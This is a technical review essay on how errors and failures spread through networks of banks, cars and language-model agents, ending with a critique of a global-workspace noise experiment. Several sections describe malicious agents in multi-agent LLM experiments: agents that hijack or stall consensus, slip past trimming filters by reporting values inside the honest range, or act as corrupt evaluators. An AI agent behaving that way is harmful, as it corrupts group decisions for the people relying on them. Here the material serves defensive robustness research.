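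Such a system is hard to test. If one error in a thousand spreads everywhere, a developer who injects 500 random errors has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no large cascade. The error that causes a collapse also looks the same beforehand as the errors that die out. Near the bottom of the range, by contrast, cascades come in all sizes, so a developer would probably see some medium-sized ones before a large one.

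Differences between nodes can make large cascades more or less likely. Watts found that varied thresholds make them possible in more networks, because a node with a low threshold can be vulnerable and still have many neighbours to influence. A few gullible agents with many readers might make a team fragile in the same way. Uneven numbers of links make large cascades less likely when the failure starts at a random node, because the vulnerable nodes are then mostly those with few links, which can't pass the failure to many others.

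Language-model agents don't follow Watts's rule exactly. Baumann and Starnini asked a small model whether it would share a political post, and told it how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. The model almost never said yes when 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it said yes between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A fixed number of accounts doesn't explain the answers either. The model became more likely than not to say yes when about 6 of 20 accounts had shared the post, but with 152 accounts it took between 12 and 18.

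For agents like these, dense connections should still offer some protection, but less than Watts's rule predicts. Repeated exposure could weaken that protection further. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, an agent that had declined to share a post decided again whenever another contact shared it. An agent with a 10 percent chance of sharing at each exposure has a 65 percent chance of sharing within ten exposures.

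Spread also depends on the content and its source. When one of its three contacts had shared a post, the model passed on a post about gun rights 82 percent of the time and each of three other posts at most 23 percent of the time. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a temperature forecast. Agents accepted a plausible forecast when three experts or about nine unreliable peers had accepted it. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted it after one peer had, while highly sceptical agents never accepted it.

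Depending on its instructions, the same language model can therefore accept a claim from a single source, as in simple contagion, wait for several sources, or resist altogether, and a diagram of who reads whom would not show which. Both experiments used small models, asked for one-word answers and gave the agents no means of checking the claim. An agent that can look up the answer may accept or reject the claim regardless of how many other agents repeat it.

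### When a failed node's work moves to others

When a power station shuts down, the remaining stations have more to supply. Motter and Lai (2002) model failures of this kind in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is its initial load plus a safety margin. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the traffic shifts again.

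Motter and Lai tested networks of about 5,000 nodes, including scale-free ones, in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. With a safety margin of 20 percent, removing the single node with the highest load disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little damage. In a network where every node had three links, no single removal caused a cascade, even with a margin of 5 percent.

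Losing a node with a high load can damage a network more than losing the nodes with the most links. In the power grid of the western United States, links are spread fairly evenly across nodes, but loads are very uneven. In simulations, removing a node with a high load left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing the nodes with the most links caused no such collapse.

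More links reduce the damage in this model. Suppose each of 20 agents handles eight tasks an hour and can manage ten. When one agent fails, the agents linked to it divide its tasks equally. In a ring, its two neighbours get four extra tasks each, which overloads both, and the failure spreads round the ring. In a complete network, the other 19 agents each get less than half a task more. This network can lose four agents without overloading the rest. If it loses a fifth, the remaining 15 agents have 160 tasks an hour but can manage only 150, so they all become overloaded at once.

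The model fits agents with limited capacity that pick up one another's work, such as a team of reviewers sharing one queue. It doesn't describe the spread of a false claim, because an agent that accepts a claim doesn't reduce the load on the agent that sent it. It also doesn't fit failures that create extra work for every agent instead of dividing it among them. For example, if an agent that filters messages for a shared board breaks down, every reader has to deal with all the unfiltered messages.

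### Small and large losses among banks

The flip from safe to unsafe in a dense network has an exact counterpart in finance. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies banks that have lent to one another. Each bank earns a return and must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before it repays other banks. If it can't repay those banks in full, it defaults, and they divide what is left in proportion to what it owes them. In the ring, each bank owes all of its interbank debt to one other bank, while in the complete network it owes the same amount to each of the others.

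Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if the debts between banks are large enough, how well a network withstands a loss at one bank depends on whether the loss exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the number of banks times the spare money each normally has after paying its outside creditors. Below it, the complete network is the most stable and the ring is the least stable. Above it, the complete network and the ring are jointly the least stable, and a network of weakly linked groups is more stable than either.

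For example, suppose each of five banks normally earns 10, owes 9 to outside creditors and owes 100 in total to other banks. Each has 1 to spare, so the critical loss is 5. If one bank loses 4.5 of its earnings, it has 96.5 to pay the 100 it owes other banks, a shortfall of 3.5. In the complete network, each of its four creditors loses about 0.9, which its spare money covers. In the ring, a single creditor loses the whole 3.5. It covers 1 and passes on a shortfall of 2.5. The next bank passes on 1.5 and the one after that passes on 0.5, which the last bank can absorb.

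If the loss is 6, the five banks together have too little to cover it. In the complete network, each creditor's share is now more than it can absorb, so all four default. They then pay less to one another and to the first bank, which in turn pays them less. The number of banks that default, counting the one that made the loss, is:

| | Loss of 4.5 | Loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 5 |
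| Ring | 4 | 5 |
| Separate groups of two and three | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The separate groups limit the defaults by leaving more of the loss with outside creditors. With a loss of 6, the first bank's outside creditors lose 3 or 4 in the separate groups, and the banks in the other group are unharmed. In the complete network, those creditors lose only 1, but every bank defaults.

The critical size of a loss is also divided by the number of banks hit. If two of the five banks suffer equal losses at once, the critical size is 2.5 for each instead of 5. A dense system that has survived every loss that hit one bank at a time may therefore still fail when two losses of ordinary size coincide.

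The result depends on default. A bank that earns too little pays its creditors less, but one that earns more than it needs doesn't pay them extra, so gains and losses don't pass through the network linearly. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that if gains and losses did pass through linearly, they would cancel out equally well in any arrangement, and the ring would be no worse than the others.

### Harm that is divided and harm that is copied

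Dense connections protect banks from small losses by dividing each loss among creditors. When four creditors share a loss of 3.5, their individual losses add up to 3.5. Sharing a false claim among agents doesn't divide it. If four agents read "The bridge is safe" and believe it, each of them holds the whole claim, as does the agent that wrote it, and adding a fifth reader doesn't make the error smaller for the first four.

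The proof that a complete network is best under small shocks therefore gives no reason to expect dense sharing to protect agents from false claims. Independent evidence is probably the closest thing agents have to a bank's spare money. Four banks can each cover a quarter of a loss, but an agent with a quarter of the evidence needed to reject a claim may accept it. The agents would first have to combine their evidence, which also requires communication.

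Averaging can divide a numerical error among agents. Suppose 20 agents each replace their own estimate with the average of all 20, and only one of the original estimates is wrong, by 1. Every agent ends up wrong by 0.05, and the errors still add up to 1, just as the banks' losses did. If the agents instead all read a wrong number from one shared entry, each copies the full error, as they would a false claim.

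When one agent in a team fails, the harm can be divided among its teammates or copied in full to each of them. If a member of a research team crashes, its colleagues might each take on a small part of its unfinished work. But if it posted a false result before crashing, each of them could also adopt the whole result. More links between agents would help the team absorb the unfinished work but, under simple contagion, would make the spread of the false result worse.

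### Losing a hub

A system can also fail because its parts can no longer reach one another, even if nothing harmful spreads. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) removed nodes from two types of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one type, most nodes had about the same number of links, while the other was scale-free.

Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average shortest route between the remaining nodes unchanged, because most of the removed nodes had few links and few routes depended on them. Removing the best-connected 5 percent instead doubled the average route's length. When about 18 percent of the nodes had been removed, starting with the largest hubs, the network broke into isolated fragments. The more even network broke up at about 28 percent, with little difference between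 random removal and removal of the best-connected nodes.

A map of the internet from that time gave more extreme results. Removing 2.5 percent of its nodes at random did not change the length of the routes between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. When about 3 percent of the best-connected nodes were removed, the network broke into disconnected pieces.

Twenty agents that communicate only through one blackboard are an extreme case of a network with a hub. If one of the 21 parts fails at random, it is almost certainly an agent, and the other 19 can keep exchanging messages. If the blackboard fails, all communication stops, and the damage depends on how much the agents need one another. Agents working on separate tasks might still finish them, but agents assembling one program from parts would probably have to stop.

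Albert and colleagues model a hub that disappears. A board that keeps running but contains false entries is instead a contagion problem, and shutting it down may be the remedy. Removing the centre of the 20-agent star lowers its λ₁ from about 4.4 to zero, because the remaining agents have no links. Prakash and colleagues recommend protecting the nodes whose removal lowers λ₁ the most, and warn that these may include nodes with few links, if those links join groups that otherwise have little contact.

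The most dangerous node can differ depending on how failure spreads. When it spreads through overloads, the most dangerous node is usually one of those that carry the most traffic. In Watts's model, hubs are much more likely than average nodes to start a large cascade if links are very unevenly distributed, but not if most nodes have similar numbers of links. For large losses among banks, Acemoglu and colleagues measure the distance between two banks by every chain of debt between them and the size of each debt. The bank closest to all the others by this measure can cause the most defaults, and it may not be the one that ranks highest on the usual measures of a node's importance.

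## Cases where more sharing makes a system more robust

Some systems keep disturbances small only if their parts share information widely. Control engineers have proved this for lines of automated cars, and computer scientists have proved it for groups that must agree even though some members are faulty. In simple contagion, by contrast, extra links can only help a false claim spread.

### Following the car ahead

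A platoon is a line of automated cars driving close together. In the simplest design, each car uses radar to keep a fixed distance behind the car in front. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* that small disturbances can grow without limit as such a platoon gets longer. The proof covers identical cars with any linear controller, meaning one whose response doubles when the error doubles.

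An error in one gap causes an error in the next, because each car follows the movements of the car ahead. Let T(ω) be the factor by which an error that oscillates at frequency ω changes from one gap to the next. Very slow errors pass on at full size, so T(0) = 1, because a car that keeps a fixed distance has to copy slow movements exactly. Very fast errors die out because the car can't respond quickly enough. For any stable controller of this kind,

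∫₀^∞ ln|T(ω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where errors shrink and positive where they grow. Since the integral can't be negative, growth at some frequencies must offset the shrinkage at high ones. A better controller can change where the growth occurs but can't remove it.

In Seiler and colleagues' example, gap errors that oscillate about once every seven seconds grow by 21 percent from each gap to the next, so after ten steps they are almost seven times as large. In a simulation of six cars accelerating to 20 metres per second, the cars farthest from the leader had the largest gap errors.

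If the leader broadcasts its position and each car gives equal weight to the leader and to the car ahead, T halves at every frequency. Its peak falls from 1.21 to 0.605, so less than 1 percent of an error remains after ten steps. Seiler and colleagues prove that the worst-case gain from disturbances to gap errors then stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many cars join.

Information from one more neighbour doesn't have the same effect. If each car also measures the distance to the car behind it, and responds equally to both neighbours, the worst-case gain still grows at least as fast as the square root of the platoon's length, unless the controller also reacts to the accumulated error. Making each gap proportional to speed solves the problem without communication, but then fewer cars fit on the road, and some uses, such as aircraft flying in formation to save fuel, need fixed spacing.

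The cars could also follow only the leader's broadcast. Errors would then not pass from gap to gap, but a car would not respond if the one directly in front of it braked unexpectedly. Using both sources is a compromise between stopping errors from spreading and avoiding a collision with the car ahead.

### When the broadcast is late, lost or wrong

We can add a broadcast delay to Seiler and colleagues' equations, which don't include one. If every car receives the leader's position equally late, the delay cancels out when we compare one car with the next, so errors still shrink along the line. But the delay changes the gaps between cars. At 20 metres per second, a position that is 0.1 seconds old is 2 metres behind the true one. The first gap is then 1 metre too long, the second is 0.5 metres too long, and so on.

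Unequal delays are more dangerous. If only one car receives its data 0.1 seconds late, it drops back by 1 metre and the car behind it ends up half a metre too close, but the error shrinks for cars further back. Delay is less harmful here than in Itkin's experiments with late verifiers because the leader doesn't react to the followers. The broadcast isn't part of a feedback loop, so a delay in it can't make the platoon unstable.

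If the broadcast fails altogether, errors again grow along the platoon. The platoon may do worse than one that never had a broadcast, because its cars respond only half as strongly to the car ahead. With the numbers in Seiler and colleagues' example, the peak of T rises to about 1.34, and ten steps multiply an error by about 18 instead of seven. A platoon that relies on a broadcast therefore needs a second set of controller settings for when the signal disappears.

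Keeping the last value received isn't always safe. In Du and Chan's model of language models in control systems, the controller keeps its previous settings when a call to the language model fails. That might work well for a target speed, but a leader's position is 20 metres out of date after one second, and every car would be using the same wrong position.

A false broadcast also affects every car. Suppose it puts the leader 10 metres ahead of its true position. The first follower's radar and the broadcast then differ by 10 metres, and the car settles halfway between them, 5 metres too far forward. Without the radar, its target position would be off by the full 10 metres. The radar halves the error, but the car still hits the leader if the intended gap was 5 metres.

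### Order across a whole formation

Seiler and colleagues' result concerns errors that grow as they pass from car to car. Even without such growth, a long platoon can become disordered if small random disturbances affect every car. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) simulated 100 vehicles that reacted only to their neighbours. Each vehicle kept a fairly steady distance from the next, but the platoon as a whole slowly stretched and contracted.

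Small errors in many gaps add up. If 100 gaps each have an independent error of 10 centimetres, the length of the whole line is typically off by about 1 metre. Bamieh and colleagues measure this accumulated error by how far each member strays from the group's average. When members of a line or ring move towards their neighbours' values, the typical deviation grows with the square root of the group's size. For vehicles that measure only their neighbours' relative positions and speeds, it grows with the size to the power 1.5, so a line of vehicles four times as long has deviations eight times as large.

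The deviations stop growing with the platoon's length if every vehicle also has a common reference for where it should be and how fast it should move. Bamieh and colleagues prove that a broad class of linear controllers that use only local information can't achieve this in a line if their effort is limited. Controllers could keep a longer line in formation by reacting more strongly as it grew, but real engines and brakes have limits.

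A team of agents writing a long manual could drift in a similar way if each agent checks its terminology only against the neighbouring chapters. Each chapter might closely match the next while the first and last use different words for the same component. A glossary that all the agents read would prevent this drift, although a mistake in the glossary would appear in every chapter.

Networks with more routes between members can limit deviations without broadcasting. In a three-dimensional grid, where each member reads six neighbours and moves towards their values, the typical deviation stays bounded however large the grid is. Vehicles that measure only relative positions and speeds would need a five-dimensional grid to achieve this, which cars can't form but a communication network could imitate.

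### Agreement when some members lie

The cars in these models may be disturbed, but they all follow their instructions. Computer scientists also study groups in which some members may do anything, including telling different members different things. They call such faults Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan when some of them are traitors.

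A group of three can't guarantee agreement if one member is a traitor. Suppose A tells B to attack, and C reports that A ordered a retreat. B can't tell whether A gave conflicting orders or C is lying about what A said. With a fourth member, D, B can also ask D what A ordered and go with the majority. In general, a group can guarantee agreement despite f faulty members only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because C would then have to show B the order that A signed.

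The group also needs enough routes for its messages. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut it into separate pieces. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that a group with f faulty members can reach agreement exactly when f is less than a third of the group and the connectivity is at least 2f + 1.

Sparse networks fail because honest members can't check a message by enough separate routes. In a ring of 20 agents, any two that aren't neighbours are connected by only two routes. If a faulty agent on one route changes a message, the receiver gets two versions and can't tell which is true. The ring therefore can't tolerate even one faulty agent. A complete network of 20 can tolerate six, because tolerating f faulty agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total, which is 19 when f is six.

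### Discarding extreme values

These results show that a suitable procedure exists, but it may be complicated and may require every member to know the layout of the whole network. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a much simpler rule for agreeing on a number. Each agent assumes that at most F of the agents it reads are faulty. It discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own, or every value on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

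Suppose four honest agents hold 10, 11, 12 and 13, a faulty agent reports 1000, and F is 1. If the agents averaged all five values, each would move to 209.2, and their values would approach 1000 if the faulty agent kept reporting it. With the trimming rule, the agent at 11 discards 1000 and 10, then averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. The agents at 12 and 13 also move to 12. The agent at 10 moves to 11.5 and approaches 12 in later rounds.

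If no agent reads more than F faulty ones, the honest agents' values stay within their starting range in any network. But a faulty agent can still steer the group within that range, for example by reporting 12.9 every round. The protection also fails abruptly past a threshold, as it did for the banks. If two agents report 1000 and F is still 1, the agent at 11 discards only one of those reports and moves to 259.

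The rule also discards true values that are unusual. If the agent reporting 1000 were the only one with a working sensor, the other four would ignore it and settle on a wrong answer. A larger F protects against more faults but makes it harder for a few well-informed agents to correct the rest.

High connectivity doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent reads the other three in its group and two in the other group, which gives the network a connectivity of 5. If one group holds 0, the other holds 10, and F is 2, every agent discards both values it receives from the other group. No agent ever changes its value, even though none is faulty.

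To prevent such a deadlock, some agent must read enough others outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, at least one group contains an agent that reads r or more agents outside that group. The trimming rule brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. Adding links never makes a network less robust in this sense, and the complete network is the most robust.

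Extra links help here, unlike in simple contagion, because a trimming agent ignores up to F extreme values on each side and moves only when more than F neighbours disagree with it in the same direction. It resembles the nodes in Watts's model that switch only after several neighbours have switched. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) applies the same kind of robustness to consensus and contagion.

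Sharing can also help by forcing a faulty agent to tell everyone the same thing. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*, point out that an attacker can send different values to different neighbours over private links but not in a broadcast. Suppose three honest agents hold 10, 11 and 12, two other agents are faulty, and F is 2. Over private links, the faulty agents can send each honest agent a value equal to its own. Each honest agent then discards the values of the other two honest agents, and none of them changes its value.

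If faulty agents have to post their values on a board that everyone reads, they can't send different values to different agents. Under LeBlanc and colleagues' conditions, trimming in a complete network with F faulty agents needs 3F + 1 agents in total when messages are private, but only 2F + 1 when they are public. A reliable public board therefore raises the share of faulty agents the group can tolerate from just under a third to just under a half.

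### Trials with language-model agents

The theorems assume that honest agents follow an exact rule, but a language model given a list of proposals may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Every agent saw every proposal, and none had a stake in which number won. A group succeeded if, within 50 rounds, two thirds of its agents voted to stop while all the honest agents held the same number, and that number was one an honest agent had started with.

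Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded, although none of these groups had a faulty member. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Groups using a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, compared with 15.8 percent for those using one with 8 billion. Merely warning the larger model's agents that some members might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

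When the researchers did add malicious agents, the group usually ran out of time and rarely stopped with an invalid result. These groups were fragile in that one bad member could stop them from finishing, but the bad member didn't plant a false value.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether trimming helps in a similar game. A program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent, a small model with 3 billion parameters, saw the list and chose its next number. In a group of 15 honest agents and two malicious ones, agreement rose from one of ten trials without the filter to all ten with it. Under the classical bound, such a group should tolerate up to seven malicious agents, but without the filter it often failed with two.

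The filter may have helped mainly by simplifying the agents' task. In a test with no malicious agents, and so no attacks to block, setting the filter to discard six values at each end still raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent. That setting left each agent only two or three proposals to consider, all from the middle of the range.

The attacks also suited the filter, because Anand and Pappas told the malicious agents to push towards very high or very low numbers, which trimming removes. They didn't tell these agents about the filter, and they acknowledge that an attacker who stayed inside the honest agents' range could get past the filter. In another dense but incomplete network, the agents usually agreed without the filter, so adding it made little difference.

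Most tasks require answers in text, which has no highest or lowest values to discard. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to answers in which the agents are more confident. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a malicious agent can claim to be certain. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and revises its answer.

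Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 commonsense questions, using four strong agents, two weaker ones and one malicious agent that always reported full confidence. They tested a complete network and two with fewer links, one random and one designed for robustness. The average accuracy of all seven agents, before and after discussion, was:

| | Complete network | Random network | Designed network |
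|---|---|---|---|
| Senders report their confidence | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.0% → 20.5% | 69.5% → 37.1% |
| Readers score the answers | 69.5% → 69.5% | 69.0% → 66.2% | 68.6% → 66.7% |

The complete network did worst when agents relied on reported confidence and best when they scored the answers themselves, although the differences between networks in the second case are small for 30 questions. The amount of sharing was the same in both cases, so the number of links alone can't determine whether a team is fragile. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy in the complete network fell from 52.7 to 42.3 percent with reported confidence and stayed at about 54 percent when agents scored the answers themselves.

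Under their assumptions, Lee and colleagues' method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because an agent that is easily fooled by a certain kind of mistake may give a false answer a high score. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) instead has a separate group of evaluators score the answers, and tests the design with corrupt evaluators that give full marks to corrupt answers and zero to honest ones. Lee and colleagues warn that this design can fail when scores vary widely.

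Larger groups may be harder to hijack even if they find it harder to agree. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models an attacker who tries to pull a group towards a chosen opinion. Its theory predicts that the attack gets harder as the number of honest agents rises and as they give the attacker's messages less weight. Berdoz and colleagues' larger groups failed more often because they couldn't all settle on one number, which is a different failure from being hijacked.

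### Why the readers need separate sources

All these protections require readers to have more than one source of information, with sources that do not all fail together. A car can compare the leader's broadcast with its own radar. An agent that trims can compare values from several others, and an agent that scores answers can compare them with what it already knows.

Suppose the agents holding 10, 11, 12 and 13 exchange their values through a shared store, and a fault in the store adds 5 to every number, including each agent's own. The agents then read 15, 16, 17 and 18. No value stands out from the others, so trimming doesn't correct the error, and the agents soon agree on a value that is 5 too high.

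The same problem can arise with a store that works perfectly. A group of seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine faults, but if three of the agents take a figure from the same mistaken web page, one error has produced three faulty agents. The limit f counts faulty agents, so the theorems give no protection against a single cause that makes more than f agents faulty.

Robustness also depends on how a board stores the values. If it lists each agent's value separately, readers can see that 1000 is far from the rest and discard it. If it keeps only a running average, they see 209.2 and can't recover the four honest agents' values.

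## The experiment on noise in a global-workspace agent

The workspace was the only place where the agent in Phua's experiment stored the cues it had to remember, so it couldn't check them against another source, unlike a car in a platoon, which can compare the leader's broadcast with its own radar. The agent lost accuracy under slight noise. This is the most direct experimental support for the fragility argument, but the experiment's controls suggest that broadcasting wasn't the cause.

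### The agent and its task

The agent has to remember two cues, a colour and an object, and a separate signal prompts it for each one. An episode lasts up to 32 steps. The agent chooses from seven actions, so a random guess would be right about 14 percent of the time. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always gives the correct action, and averaged the main results over 20 agents trained from different random starting points.

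The workspace has four slots. A new item goes into the first empty one, or replaces the contents of one fixed slot if all four are full. Unlike in Baars's theory, modules don't compete for space. A small network reads all 64 numbers in the slots at once and gives each action a score.

One kind of agent has only this workspace. Another also has a self-model, a second network that reads a summary of the workspace, the agent's recurrent memory (a running record of what it has seen) and the action scores. The agent uses the self-model's output to predict whether its next report will be right, and training penalised wrong predictions. The agent normally uses the same output to choose its actions, but in a control, Phua switched off the self-model and had the agent choose its actions directly from the workspace.

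### How much noise the agents tolerated

In Phua's test, the workspace's contents had a standard deviation of 1, so a noise level of 0.04 means adding random numbers with a standard deviation 4 percent as large. The table gives the noise level at which accuracy on the reports fell to 75 percent:

| Agent | Noise level at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workspace only | about 0.04 |
| Workspace only, with dropout and weight decay | 0.033 |
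| Workspace only, with noise during training | 0.035 |
| Self-model | above 0.50 |
| Self-model switched off, actions read the workspace | above 0.50 |

The workspace-only agent was perfectly accurate without noise, but at a noise level of 0.10 its accuracy fell close to chance. The self-model agent was still right more than 80 percent of the time at 0.50, the highest level tested.

Dropout, weight decay and noise during training didn't help. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay keeps its weights small. Both are standard ways to make a network less sensitive to small details. Phua doesn't report how strong the training noise was. If it was much weaker than 0.04, it would have done little to teach the agent to tolerate stronger noise.

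The 4 percent figure may also understate the disturbance. Phua doesn't specify whether the noise stayed in the slots from one step to the next. If it did, it accumulated. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 32 steps a level of 0.04 would have become about 0.23, or 23 percent of the signal. If the agent instead read a noisy copy and kept the original clean, the noise stayed at 4 percent.

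### Whether broadcasting caused the failure

Phua attributes the workspace-only agent's failure to broadcasting, because the agent's action network read the slots directly and could not filter out the noise first.

The control with the self-model switched off is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Its action network also read the slots directly, and the same noise went into the same kind of workspace, yet the agent remained robust. Phua accepts that the self-model's place between workspace and action can't fully explain the robustness, and attributes it more broadly to how this kind of agent is built and trained.

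The experiment also hardly varies how many parts of the agent read the workspace. In the workspace-only agent, essentially one network reads it, so the workspace is just a memory. The self-model agent has a second reader, so a disturbance reaches more of its parts, and it was the more robust agent.

To attribute the fragility to sharing, we would want a similar agent that stores the cues privately and tolerates more noise. Phua trained two kinds of agent without a workspace, one of them with a recurrent memory, but neither kind received the cues, because those came through the workspace. They chose the right action on only about 15 or 16 percent of steps, so noise could not lower their accuracy much.

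A separate experiment varied the number of slots and added no noise. The agent got both reports right in 99.5 percent of episodes with four slots, 28.1 percent with two, and 0 percent with none. The agent needed its workspace, but it would equally need a private memory that held the only copy of the cues.

The extra training penalty more likely explains the difference between the two main agents. An agent that has to predict its own mistakes may learn to store the cues more distinctly, because a clear record makes the prediction easier. Training could then leave the workspace robust even after the self-model is switched off. Phua didn't test this, but measuring how far apart the stored patterns are in each kind of agent would be a simple first step.

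A workspace of this size could, in principle, tolerate far more noise than 0.04. Suppose the agent stored one cue as +1 in all 16 numbers of a slot and another cue as −1 in all 16. The distance between the two patterns would be 8, so noise would have to move the contents by 4 towards the wrong pattern to cause a mistake. At a noise level of 0.50, a shift that large is eight standard deviations and would practically never happen. Any number of parts could read this slot without making the two patterns harder to tell apart.

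### How sensitive the action network was

The action network may simply have had a high gain. For workspace agents in the experiment on slot numbers, Phua reports median Jacobian norms of about 78 to 175 along the path through the workspace. A Jacobian is the matrix of responses to small changes, and its norm summarizes it as one number. Phua doesn't say which of several possible norms this is.

Suppose the Jacobian links the 64 workspace numbers to the seven action scores. If the norm is the spectral norm, the worst-case gain used earlier, noise of 0.04 along the most sensitive direction would typically change the scores by about 3 to 7. If the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, that range is instead the typical effect of noise in all directions together. If the norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, the change could be about 20 times smaller.

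Even a gain of 100 doesn't prove that the agent is fragile. Multiplying all seven scores by ten would make the gain ten times larger, but the agent would take the same actions under the same noise because the ranking of the scores wouldn't change. A change of 5 in the scores could change the action if the correct one leads by 2, but not if it leads by 50, and Phua doesn't report these leads. The norms therefore show how a single reader could turn a small disturbance into a large one, but not that this happened here. They are also properties of the reader's network, which would be just as sensitive if it read a private memory.

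### The compressor controls

The self-model might help because it discards most of its input. It receives 89 numbers, but its output varies along only about two independent directions. If compression protects the agent, other compressors should protect it too. Phua tested this in a pilot with five training runs per agent, replacing the self-model with a network that turned the workspace's contents into 64 numbers.

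With a learned, nonlinear network in this role, the agent's accuracy fell from 88 percent without noise to 75 percent at a noise level of only 0.023. Simpler versions performed too poorly without noise to be informative. But the workspace contains only 64 numbers, so the network didn't have to discard anything. A network that had to reduce the workspace to two numbers would have been a better test of whether compression helps.

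The self-model agent also looks less reliable in the pilot than in the main result. Three of its five pilot runs stayed above 75 percent accuracy at a noise level of 0.50, but the other two fell to 75 percent at about 0.17, which is still roughly four times the noise level the workspace-only agent tolerated. If runs differ this much, an average over 20 of them could hide several that fail early.

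One agent in the pilot had a self-model but no workspace. It saw the cues directly and kept them in its recurrent memory, where Phua added the noise. Its accuracy fell to 75 percent at a noise level of 0.063, not far above the 0.04 for the workspace-only agent. The comparison is rough because the noise entered a different kind of memory and the agent was only 80 percent accurate without noise. Still, it doesn't suggest that removing the workspace makes an agent robust.

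### The correlation with poor generalisation

Phua also reports that agents with more broadcasting lost more accuracy when their surroundings differed from those in training. The correlation was about 0.39, so broadcasting accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how much accuracy they lost. Phua treats this failure in unfamiliar surroundings as a different kind from failure caused by noise in the workspace.

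The broadcasting index is also a poor guide to sharing. It is high when each slot's contents resemble those of several other slots, and it doesn't count the parts of the agent that read the slots. The index is 0.67 for four equally similar slots and 0 for two slots. Phua's agents scored 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, so the index may reflect little more than the number of slots.

Agents without a working workspace had an index of zero by definition. If their accuracy was already close to chance in familiar surroundings, they had little to lose in new ones. That alone could produce a positive correlation, even if broadcasting did not make the other agents worse at generalising.

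### Workspaces that limit what gets written

Other workspaces have tighter limits on what enters them. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built neural networks from specialist modules that compete to write to a few slots. In some versions, only a fixed number of modules can write at each step. Every module then reads the slots, giving more weight to those relevant to it, and adds what it reads to its own state. The modules therefore keep information of their own, whereas Phua's agent depended on the workspace alone for its cues.

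Goyal and colleagues compared this design with one in which modules exchange information in pairs. In one task, the networks predicted the paths of bouncing balls, and a score close to 1 meant that they kept the balls well separated internally. Pairwise exchange scored 0.28. A shared workspace scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. Sharing can work much better than pairwise exchange, but its performance depends heavily on the number of slots. They measured performance on ordinary tasks rather than under internal noise, so these scores don't establish that the workspace is robust.

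Their slots do have a form of protection. Each update follows the rule

new contents = I × tanh(proposal) + F × old contents,

where I and F are learned gates between 0 and 1, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. If I is 0.1, even an absurdly large proposal changes a number in the slot by at most 0.1. But this protects only against bad writes. Noise added after the update, as in Phua's test, would bypass the gate and reach the readers at full size. If F is 0.9, nine tenths of it would also remain at the next step, and fresh noise at every step would build up to about 2.3 times its original level.

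In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which sources write to the workspace. Their workspace combined an image, a text and a list of attributes that all described the same simple shape. They trained the workspace and the components that read from it without noise, then froze them. They then added noise to the internal representations of two of the three sources, just before they entered the workspace, and trained a small selector to set the weight of each source.

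The selector did much better than random weights when the noise was so high that the system could succeed only by ignoring the noisy sources. It also worked on tasks it had not seen during its own training. The workspace and its readers were the same with the selector as with random weights, so the difference in performance came entirely from what entered the workspace. The selector had two advantages over Phua's agent: one source was always clean, and the noise came in early enough to be kept out.

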